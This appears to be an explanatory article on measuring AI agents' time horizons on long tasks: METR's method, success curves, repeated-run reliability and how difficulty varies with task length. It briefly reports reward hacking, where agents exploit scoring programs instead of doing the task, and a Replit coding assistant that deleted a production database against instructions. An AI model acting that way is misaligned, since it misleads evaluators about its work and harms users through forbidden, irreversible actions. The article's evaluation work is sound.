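# Unpredictable AI performance on multi-hour tasks and the difficulty of forecasting capability thresholds

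## How performance on long tasks is measured

An AI agent is an AI model, nowadays a language model, with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Given a computer and a written instruction, an agent can look through files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without a person directing each step. Agents can now finish some jobs that would take a skilled professional hours or days. But the same agent may solve one task that takes a person two hours and fail another of the same length, or fail a task it solved a moment before.

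This makes it hard to predict when AI systems will have a given ability, and harder still to predict when they will have it reliably. These predictions matter outside research because many AI developers have committed to basing their safety measures on their models' measured capabilities, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government has committed to change a judgement or add a safeguard. The developer Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its work by its own AI systems. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already.

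METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also produces the standard measurements of performance on long tasks. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the organisation in 2022. Its central measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent's predicted chance of success equals a stated level, 50% unless otherwise specified.

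### Tasks and runs

METR tests every agent on the same task suite, a fixed collection of tasks. Each task comes with written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result automatically. The suite that Kwa and colleagues used in 2025 had 170 tasks from three sources:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contributed 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them the person, or the model, sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password.
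- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from 1 minute to 30 hours. A typical one, at 56 minutes, asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, where the conversion rules have to be worked out from examples.
- RE-Bench contributed seven research problems in machine learning, all with a human time of eight hours. One asks for the repair of a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model) someone has scrambled.

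METR used only part of HCAST. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task models can manage without writing out their reasoning, counts 189 tasks in the full set, grouped into 78 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes.

One example of a two-hour task is fixing a bug in a large open-source program such as Django, which programmers use to build websites. The person gets a bug report and the program's code, has to find the cause in code that other people wrote, and changes it until the program passes an automatic check. Kwa and colleagues had professionals attempt two repairs of this kind from SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of bug fixes that they used to cross-check their main results. Both repairs took between two and three hours, which is long enough for a person to lose substantial time to a wrong guess about the cause, notice the mistake, and start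 again.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In the basic 2025 set-up, the model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits its work or exhausts its budget. METR makes several independent runs of each task because results can vary. It made about eight per task in the 2025 paper, and makes six according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements. Before the scored runs, staff choose the tools and fix spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks, as part of what evaluators call elicitation. Afterwards, human reviewers check runs that people or software have flagged as possible reward hacks, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

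METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a cut-off at a human level of performance. On HCAST, the cut-off is the target score that people attempting the task also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way to the cut-off therefore counts as a failure, the same as one that makes no progress.

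### From runs to a horizon

METR measures how long each task is by timing people. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The task's human time, written t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite, METR had to use researchers' estimates instead.

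METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, whereas benchmarks have usually become harder by asking questions that fewer people can answer. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the method, explains the choice in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can solve, yet they struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that factors out rare expertise and gets closer to the number of actions a task requires. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a similar reason: agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. Human time predicts success reasonably well. In the 2025 data, a linear fit on its logarithm accounts for roughly four-fifths of the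 variation in average success.

With times and runs in hand, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent separately. This is the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for outcomes that are either yes or no. Kwa and colleagues write the probability of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With natural logarithms, the expression simplifies to

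S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The success curve S(t) is the average probability that the agent completes tasks that take humans time t. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family, so that twenty near-identical crosswords do not dominate the fit.

The number h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so S(t) is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. A more capable agent has a larger h, which shifts the whole curve towards longer tasks. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds by 2^(−β). With a very large β, success would be near-certain just below h and failure near-certain just above it. Task length would have almost no effect on the chance of success if β were close to zero.

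An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.8 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 21 minutes, because S(t) = 0.8 requires (t/h)^0.8 = 1/4, which makes t/h about 0.177. It succeeds 20% of the time on tasks that take a human a little over 11 hours, because S(t) = 0.2 requires (t/h)^0.8 = 4, which makes t/h about 5.66.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success (h = 2 hours, β = 0.8) |
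|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 21 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 11.3 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

For tasks between 21 minutes and 11.3 hours long, a 32-fold range, you can't confidently predict whether the agent will succeed from the task's length alone. Near the middle of that range, going from a one-hour task to a four-hour task only takes the agent from somewhat likely to succeed to somewhat likely to fail, even though most people would consider those very different assignments.

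The value 0.8 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 20% point lies above h by the same factor as the 80% point lies below it. The ratio between the 20% and 80% points is the square of that factor, or 16 to 36.

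A two-parameter curve simplifies by assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption by refitting the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. The 21 minutes in the example falls inside the flat stretch, so that end of the range is less reliable than it appears from the arithmetic.

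### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long a human would take. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work on its own, but the agent's working time does not enter the calculation. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds.

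An agent sometimes fails tasks shorter than its horizon and sometimes completes longer ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the measurements, wrongly introduces a model's score as the "longest task that the model can complete", although it describes the method correctly further down. The agent in the worked example fails one in five 21-minute tasks and completes one in five 11-hour tasks, so its longest completed task could easily be several times its horizon.

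METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon on this suite does not imply a two-hour horizon in legal work or biology.

Finally, a task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish in about an hour. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

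### Where the uncertain range lies

The horizon depends on the suite as well as on the agent, and in January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks with a human time of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

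The estimates for individual models also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 138 minutes under version 1.0 and 214 minutes under version 1.1, so a horizon quoted without its task suite and date can easily be off by half. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and random variation in the runs, and a relatively small share to the new software.

The best models of 2025 had their 50% point at roughly two to five hours. In METR's January 2026 table, which uses version 1.1, OpenAI's o3 is at 121 minutes, with a confidence interval from 74 to 201 minutes. GPT-5 is at about three and a half hours, with an interval from just under two hours to eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released late in the year, is at 320 minutes. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so later copies of these figures differ somewhat.) For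 a good part of 2025, then, the strongest agents available had about an even chance of completing a two-hour software task.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached tasks that take a person about a working week.

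That last figure is second-hand, but it is good enough for a rough calculation. If it refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and β is still 0.8, the agent would complete about 92% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would drop to 80% at about 7 hours and to 20% at about 226 hours, or between five and six working weeks.

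## What a 50 per cent success rate can mean

The success curve averages over tasks, so a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can arise in very different ways. An agent may solve half of the tasks on every run and never solve the others, or it may have about a 50% chance of solving each task on any given run. Success varies between tasks in the first case and between runs of the same task in the second.

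Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Both agents would have the same time horizon. The difference hardly matters to someone who gives an agent ten different two-hour tasks and lets it try each once, since they should expect about five successes either way. It matters when they run the same task every week, retry a failure, or choose which tasks to delegate.

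METR answers the question on its time horizon page with "somewhere in between", and gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. On the remaining third it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. (Its horizon on the original suite falls within that range.)

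METR now makes six runs per task. GPT-5's runs all agreed on two-thirds of the tasks, whereas six fair coin tosses all agree only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)^6). But an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed six times in a row 53% of the time, so the third of tasks that GPT-5 "always solved" probably includes some that it only usually solves.

### Ten two-hour tasks

The task-level success probability, p_i, is the chance that a given agent completes task i on a single run. Suppose an agent faces ten two-hour tasks, with p_i = 0.95 on four of them, 0.5 on two, and 0.05 on the other four. Its average success rate is (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.05)/10, or 50%.

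Evaluators describe the results of repeated runs with pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds. If runs are independent and task i has a success probability of p_i, then pass^k for that task is p_i^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The figure for a whole set of tasks is the average of the values for each task.

The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is found by squaring each task's success rate and then averaging the results. For the ten tasks, this gives (4 × 0.9025 + 2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0025)/10, or about 41%. Averaging first and then squaring would give 0.5², or 25%, which is too low. The table compares the ten tasks with the two pure cases.

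| | Five tasks always solved, five never | The ten tasks above | Every task at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs both succeed | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| Eight runs all succeed | 50% | 27% | 0.4% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 50% | 73% | 99.6% |
| Correlation between runs | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |

The three agents have the same average success rate, but their chances of eight straight successes range from one in two to one in 256. Even the four tasks with a 95% success rate each have only a 66% chance of eight straight successes (0.95^8). Those four tasks account for nearly all of the 27% in the middle column.

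The last row of the table condenses the difference into a single number. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the correlation between two runs of the same task as

(pass^2 − S²) / (S(1 − S))

where S is the average success rate at that task length. The numerator is how far pass^2 exceeds the value it would have if all the tasks were equally hard for the agent, and it equals the variance of p_i across tasks. The denominator is the total variance of a single yes-or-no result. The correlation is therefore the share of the variation in results that comes from which task the agent got, with the rest coming from luck on the day. For the ten tasks it is (0.412 − 0.25)/0.25, or about 0.65.

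The correlation also gives the chance that a second attempt at the same task succeeds. After one success, that chance is S plus the correlation times (1 − S), or 82% here. After one failure, it is S times (1 − correlation), or 18%. If the attempts were independent, like coin tosses, both figures would be 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure called outcome consistency, the average of (2p_i − 1)² over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always or never solves each task and 0 if every task is a coin toss. For the ten tasks it is also 0.65, because the two formulas agree whenever the average success rate is 50%. At other averages they can differ. An agent with a 95% chance of solving each task would have an outcome consistency of 0.81, because its results nearly always repeat, but a correlation of zero, because its chance of success is the same on every task.

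Evaluators don't know p_i, so they have to estimate these measures from a handful of runs. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in six runs, pass^2 is 6/15, or 40%, a little below the 44% from squaring 4/6. For pass@2, the same method gives 14/15, since only one of the fifteen pairs consists of two failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter, says both formulas require that earlier attempts not change the state of the world for later ones.

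*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that the benchmark τ-bench introduced the pass^k measure in 2024. It also reports that GPT-4o, a model long since superseded, then completed 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs.

### What repeated runs show

METR's split into thirds is similar to the ten-task example. If an evaluator ran each of the ten tasks six times, the agent would on average succeed on every run for about three tasks, fail on every run for three, and have mixed results on four. If the overall success rate is close to 50%, METR's split implies a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how lopsided the results are in the mixed third.

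That covers one model on a narrow range of task lengths. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen looked at all the task lengths and AI systems in their data. They grouped each system's repeated runs of the same task and found that in 83% of these groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if every run had been independent, with the success probability that the fitted curve gives for a task of that length.

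The 60% may seem high for independent runs. It arises because most combinations of system and task are far from the horizon, where the outcome is close to settled. Take the agent from the earlier example, with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, and suppose that its success depends on nothing but task length:

| Human time of the task | Chance that six independent runs all agree |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 97% |
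| 1 minute | 88% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 1 hour | 7% |
| 2 hours | 3% |
| 40 hours | 59% |

A strong agent will succeed on every run of many very short tasks, and a weak agent will fail on every run of nearly all long ones. These unanimous results are not evidence about either kind of unevenness, but an excess of them over what the independent model predicts is. Under that model, about 60% of the sets should have been unanimous, and 83% were. Therefore, either tasks that take humans the same time must differ a good deal for the same agent, for reasons other than length, or something other than the task makes the agent's runs agree.

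Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose using the gap between pass^k and the kth power of the single-run success rate as a warning sign that runs are not independent. They list task difficulty, a common prompt template and a shared cache as possible causes. The gap alone doesn't show which is responsible. If six runs all fail because the same server was overloaded, the task may still be solvable.

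Zhao tested for this in METR's public data, as part of an analysis of whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. He compared pairs of runs from the same batch, which should agree more often if shared conditions made runs agree, with pairs from batches that started at least an hour apart. Pooled over all models, the excess correlation was −0.04 in the current task suite, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09, and 0.01 in the original suite. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would usually miss a true excess of 0.1 and could not detect a fault that affected every batch. Differences between tasks remain the most natural explanation for most of the unanimity.

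Those differences are partly specific to each agent. Fithian and Nguyen used a more elaborate model that gives every task its own difficulty and every AI system its own ability, but they still had to add a parameter for correlation between a system's runs of the same task. Two equally able systems can be good at different things, so a task's general difficulty does not determine whether a particular agent will solve it. The parameter also reduces the weight given to repeated runs, since these partly duplicate one another. With a correlation of 0.65, six runs of one task give about as much information about an average success rate as 1.4 runs on separate tasks.

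#### How much shorter the horizon becomes

The same information can be expressed as how short tasks must be for an agent to succeed several times in a row. In an October preprint, *The Reliability Gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) fitted curves to METR's data for the probability that four runs all succeed. Zhao reports that the 50% horizon for four successes was shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of 2.33 on the original task suite and 2.39 on the current one (geometric means across models). An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes.

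Two extreme cases help to judge whether that factor is large. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, four runs would all succeed as often as one, and the horizon wouldn't shrink. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent, it would have a 50% chance of four successes only on tasks where a single run succeeds 84% of the time, because 0.84^4 is about one half. With a β of 0.8, this happens at one-eighth of the horizon, or 15 minutes. The observed 50 minutes is much longer than in this second case, but requiring four successes still shortens the horizon by more than half.

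#### Evidence from outside METR's tasks

Researchers have also repeated runs on tasks other than METR's. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling. It repeated runs for one agent, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the software Claude Code, which attempted each of 107 tasks three times under identical conditions.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average single-run success | Solved at least once in three runs | Solved in all three runs |
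|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 | 1 |

These counts imply a correlation of about 0.5 on the easy and medium tasks but only about 0.2 on the hard ones. The agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. So its 13.7% success rate on hard tasks comes mostly from tasks that it can solve but usually doesn't, rather than from tasks it solves every time. The numbers are small enough that different results on a couple of tasks would noticeably change the correlation for the hard group. Still, they suggest that the balance between the two kinds of unevenness can change with difficulty, even for one agent on one benchmark.

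Of these studies, the one by Khanal and colleagues has the most runs. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, split evenly across four ranges of estimated human time. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, giving 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler software, the average single-run success rate was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% between 5 and 30 minutes, 51% between 30 minutes and 2 hours, and 52% above 2 hours.

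The average hides large differences between fields. Scores, which give partial credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent.

Scores on short tasks were also a poor guide to which model would do best on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, at 76% and 75%. On tasks of more than two hours, Llama succeeded 55% of the time and Qwen 34%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but came fourth on the longest, at 67%.

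Khanal and colleagues' tables show that average success falls as tasks get longer. They don't show whether runs of the same task also differ in outcome more often, because the paper defines pass^k but tabulates success rates for single runs. The published results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that capability and reliability diverge as tasks get longer.

Khanal and colleagues' "variance amplification factor" also does not show whether a model's results vary between runs of the same task. It divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The four strongest models have factors of about 2.4 to 2.6, while the other six have factors below 1.3. Khanal and colleagues take high values to mean that capable models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on long tasks. But the variance of any yes-or-no result is S(1 − S), where S is the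 average success rate, so the averages alone nearly determine the factor. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, which gives 0.250/0.198, or 1.26, the published value. A model that always solved the same 83% of long tasks and never solved the rest would also have a high factor, even though its results did not vary between runs.

The study offers one possible reason why an agent can succeed in one run of a task and fail in another. Some runs begin sensibly but degenerate into disorganised tool use, which Khanal and colleagues detect by measuring how scattered the agent's last five tool calls are. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models in the study, and in 4% or fewer by the others. An agent that occasionally becomes disorganised would fail some runs of tasks it can otherwise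 solve. However, Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked the detector against hand-labelled runs, and varied tool use can also be legitimate exploration. None of the ten models did better on tasks of more than half an hour when given a notepad to keep track of their work.

### Retrying and choosing

Retrying helps a user only when an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. An agent that always solves five of the ten tasks and never solves the other five gains nothing from eight attempts, whereas one with an independent 50% chance on each attempt reaches 75% with a single retry.

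In the mixed example, the benefit of retrying fades quickly. Suppose the user has a reliable automatic check and lets the agent attempt each of the ten tasks up to eight times, stopping at the first success. The expected number of solved tasks rises from 5 to 7.3, but the expected number of runs rises from 10 to 35, and 27 of those go to the four tasks where the agent has a 5% chance. Each additional success takes about 11 additional runs. Allowing at most one retry per task yields fewer additional successes, but each requires only about six additional runs.

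Each retry is less likely to succeed than the last because every failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. The next attempt has an 18% chance of success after one failure, 11% after two and about 5% after seven. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends including failed attempts, recovery work and reviewers' time when calculating the cost per success. Heavy retrying looks less attractive by this measure than by pass@k.

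Retries also require someone or something to recognise success. Without a check, the user has eight candidate solutions and no way to tell which are right, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 50%. In the example, voting also leaves the average at 50%. If correct answers match and the user accepts an answer that most runs give, the 95% tasks almost always succeed and the 5% tasks almost always fail.

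Some failures can't be retried, because they change the conditions the next run starts from. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant made by the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

The appropriate measure therefore depends on how people will use the agent. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain business software, reports the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs. It leaves out pass@k on the grounds that success after many retries doesn't match the intended use.

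Choosing which tasks to give the agent helps in the opposite situation, where repeated runs of a task usually have the same result but success rates differ between tasks. It would not help if every task were a coin toss. A user who could identify the four 95% tasks in the example and assign only those would see a 95% success rate from an agent that scores 50% overall.

It is hard to know which tasks they are. Past runs of the same task are a good guide. In the example, one success raises the chance of another to 82%, and two in a row raise it to 89%. This works for a report that an agent compiles every Monday, but much less well for a job it has never been given. Results from other AI systems are a weaker guide because of the agent-specific differences that Fithian and Nguyen had to allow for.

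The agent's own confidence could in principle help predict which tasks it will solve. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration, whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time, from discrimination, whether it is more confident on the tasks it goes on to solve. An agent that stated 50% for each of the ten tasks would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing among them. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that follows these measures, calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, but trends in discrimination differ between benchmarks.

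## Why tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for AI

The time horizon relies on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer. That relationship holds well across METR's whole suite, where tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, but it doesn't help compare tasks of the same length. GPT-5 always solved some tasks of around two hours and never solved others. Explaining that difference requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human time.

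### Ability and difficulty

Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers use, provides such a measure. It gives each test-taker a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. Here the test-takers are agents and the questions are tasks. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, an agent with ability a completes a task of difficulty d with probability

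p = σ(a − d)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve. If ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is three units higher, 95%. If ability is three units lower, the agent succeeds 5% of the time.

The ten two-hour tasks in the earlier example fit this description. Four have a difficulty about three units below the agent's ability, two match it, and four are about three units above it. On the success curve with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.8, the agent's success rate would normally reach 95% only on tasks of about 3 minutes and fall to 5% only on tasks of about 79 hours. So tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty for an agent as much as tasks of very different lengths.

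Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so statisticians estimate them by finding the values that best match the whole table of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty, and an agent that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The estimates don't use how long a task takes humans. The drawback is that an ability of 4 means nothing by itself, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

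METR's horizon solves that problem by tying the scale to hours of human work. Its success curve is the formula above with β log h as the ability and β log t as the difficulty. But in this formula, two tasks of the same length always have the same difficulty.

Fithian and Nguyen add that room. In the fuller of their two models, the log of agent j's odds of completing task i is α_j − βθ_i, where α_j is the agent's ability and θ_i is the task's difficulty. The difficulty has three parts:

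θ_i = f(log t_i) + ξ_F + ε_i

- f(log t_i) is the difficulty expected from the task's human time. The function f is a curve that can bend but never slopes downwards, and it is the same for every agent.
- ξ_F is the effect of the task's family. If agents find crosswords harder than other tasks of the same length, this number is positive for every crossword.
- ε_i is the remainder, which belongs to the individual task. It also absorbs errors in the human time, because a task that METR has timed wrongly will look unusually easy or hard for its length.

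The family effects and remainders average zero, and the model estimates how much they vary at each task length. METR's current suite has 79 families.

### How well human time predicts difficulty

Fithian and Nguyen conclude that human time strongly predicts difficulty across the whole suite. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for METR's original 170 tasks. It estimates difficulty using a version of item-response theory in which tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. A straight line relating the logarithm of human time to estimated difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81).

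However, that figure depends heavily on the very short tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by LessWrong user shash42, questioned whether the relationship holds for tasks longer than a minute. A commenter redid METR's calculation without the single-step tasks, which take people up to half a minute. Average success still fell by 7 or 8 percentage points for each doubling of human time, but R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51.

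One of the METR researchers replied that a narrower range of task lengths always lowers R². If a suite contained only 47-minute tasks, human time could not explain any of the differences between them, and R² would be zero even if the general relationship were real. METR built the single-step tasks partly to widen the range. The reply is a good defence of the overall trend, which the nearly unchanged slope also supports. But a user choosing between several two-hour jobs is in much the same position as someone with only 47-minute tasks, so the R² of 0.83 is of very little use for predicting which jobs will succeed.

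Liu and colleagues also worked in reverse, using models' results to predict how long people would take. On Cybench, a collection of hacking-contest puzzles, 92% of their predictions were between half and double the recorded human time, but R² was only 0.45. They left out puzzles that no model had solved, which probably removed some of the tasks where human time and AI difficulty match least.

#### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

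In METR's suite, a 20-minute task is on average only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one, because the curve f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Some tasks in this range are still much harder for agents than others, but length is a poor predictor of which ones.

This changes what a rise in the horizon means. Suppose that difficulty rises by 0.5 units between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 2 units between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) The two agents below both need a tenfold longer horizon:

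| Starting horizon | New horizon | Ability needed | Success on tasks at the new horizon, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.5 units more | 38% → 50% |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 2 units more | 12% → 50% |

The first agent was already completing more than a third of 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement takes it across the whole flat stretch. The second agent needs four times as much improvement for the same tenfold rise. Under METR's straight-line assumption, both agents would need the same amount of improvement.

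To check that the bend was real, Fithian and Nguyen divided the task families into five groups, fitted their models on four and predicted results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They compared their models with a variant of METR's (2026) standard method that gives all AI systems the same slope. METR had also tried this variant, which was more accurate than the standard method on 11 of 12 measures. Both new models were more accurate than the variant on all 12.

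Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for the 50% horizons of current agents. The curve also may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Another flat stretch there would let the horizon rise quickly without much improvement in ability.

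When Fithian and Nguyen rescaled their ability scores to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much more capable each system is than the last, even where the horizon in minutes is inaccurate.

### Differences between domains

Everything above concerns one suite of mostly software tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks with public scores. The table groups the main results, which are historical because the models are now out of date.

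| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Horizon of the best models, 2025 | How well length predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and competition programming | METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | well, and especially well on LiveCodeBench |
| Competition mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | consistently across models on Mock AIME |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | poorly for the best models |
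| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | METR assumed the same slope as on its own suite |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful value | hardly at all |

METR also included SWE-bench Verified and used a different method to examine Tesla's self-driving software. Individual results are rough because many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, equivalent to a β of about 0.87 in the notation used here, and found the horizon that reproduced the score. The short horizons for computer use depend on that assumption.

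LiveCodeBench shows that human time can predict difficulty without causing it. METR suspects that the benchmark's hard programming problems are harder in other ways besides taking longer. People will take a long time to solve a problem that needs an unusual insight, and many models will fail it, because the insight is hard to find. The result for Mock AIME, a set of practice questions for a mathematics contest, is weaker evidence because difficulty was partly built into the human times. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long each question should take, then adjusted the times using assumed success rates for people.

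Videos are the clearest exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suggests that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow much with the length of the video. To check whether long irrelevant passages explained this, METR considered only the parts of each video relevant to the question, and again found little or no relationship between length and success. A video's length is also a poor measure of human time, because people can skip through it, so these results are stronger evidence against using video length to measure difficulty than against using human time.

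A task's price, like its length, is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on better-paid jobs, although pay should roughly reflect hours of work. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), says he still doesn't know why.

#### Text-based work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do. Workers with relevant experience rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

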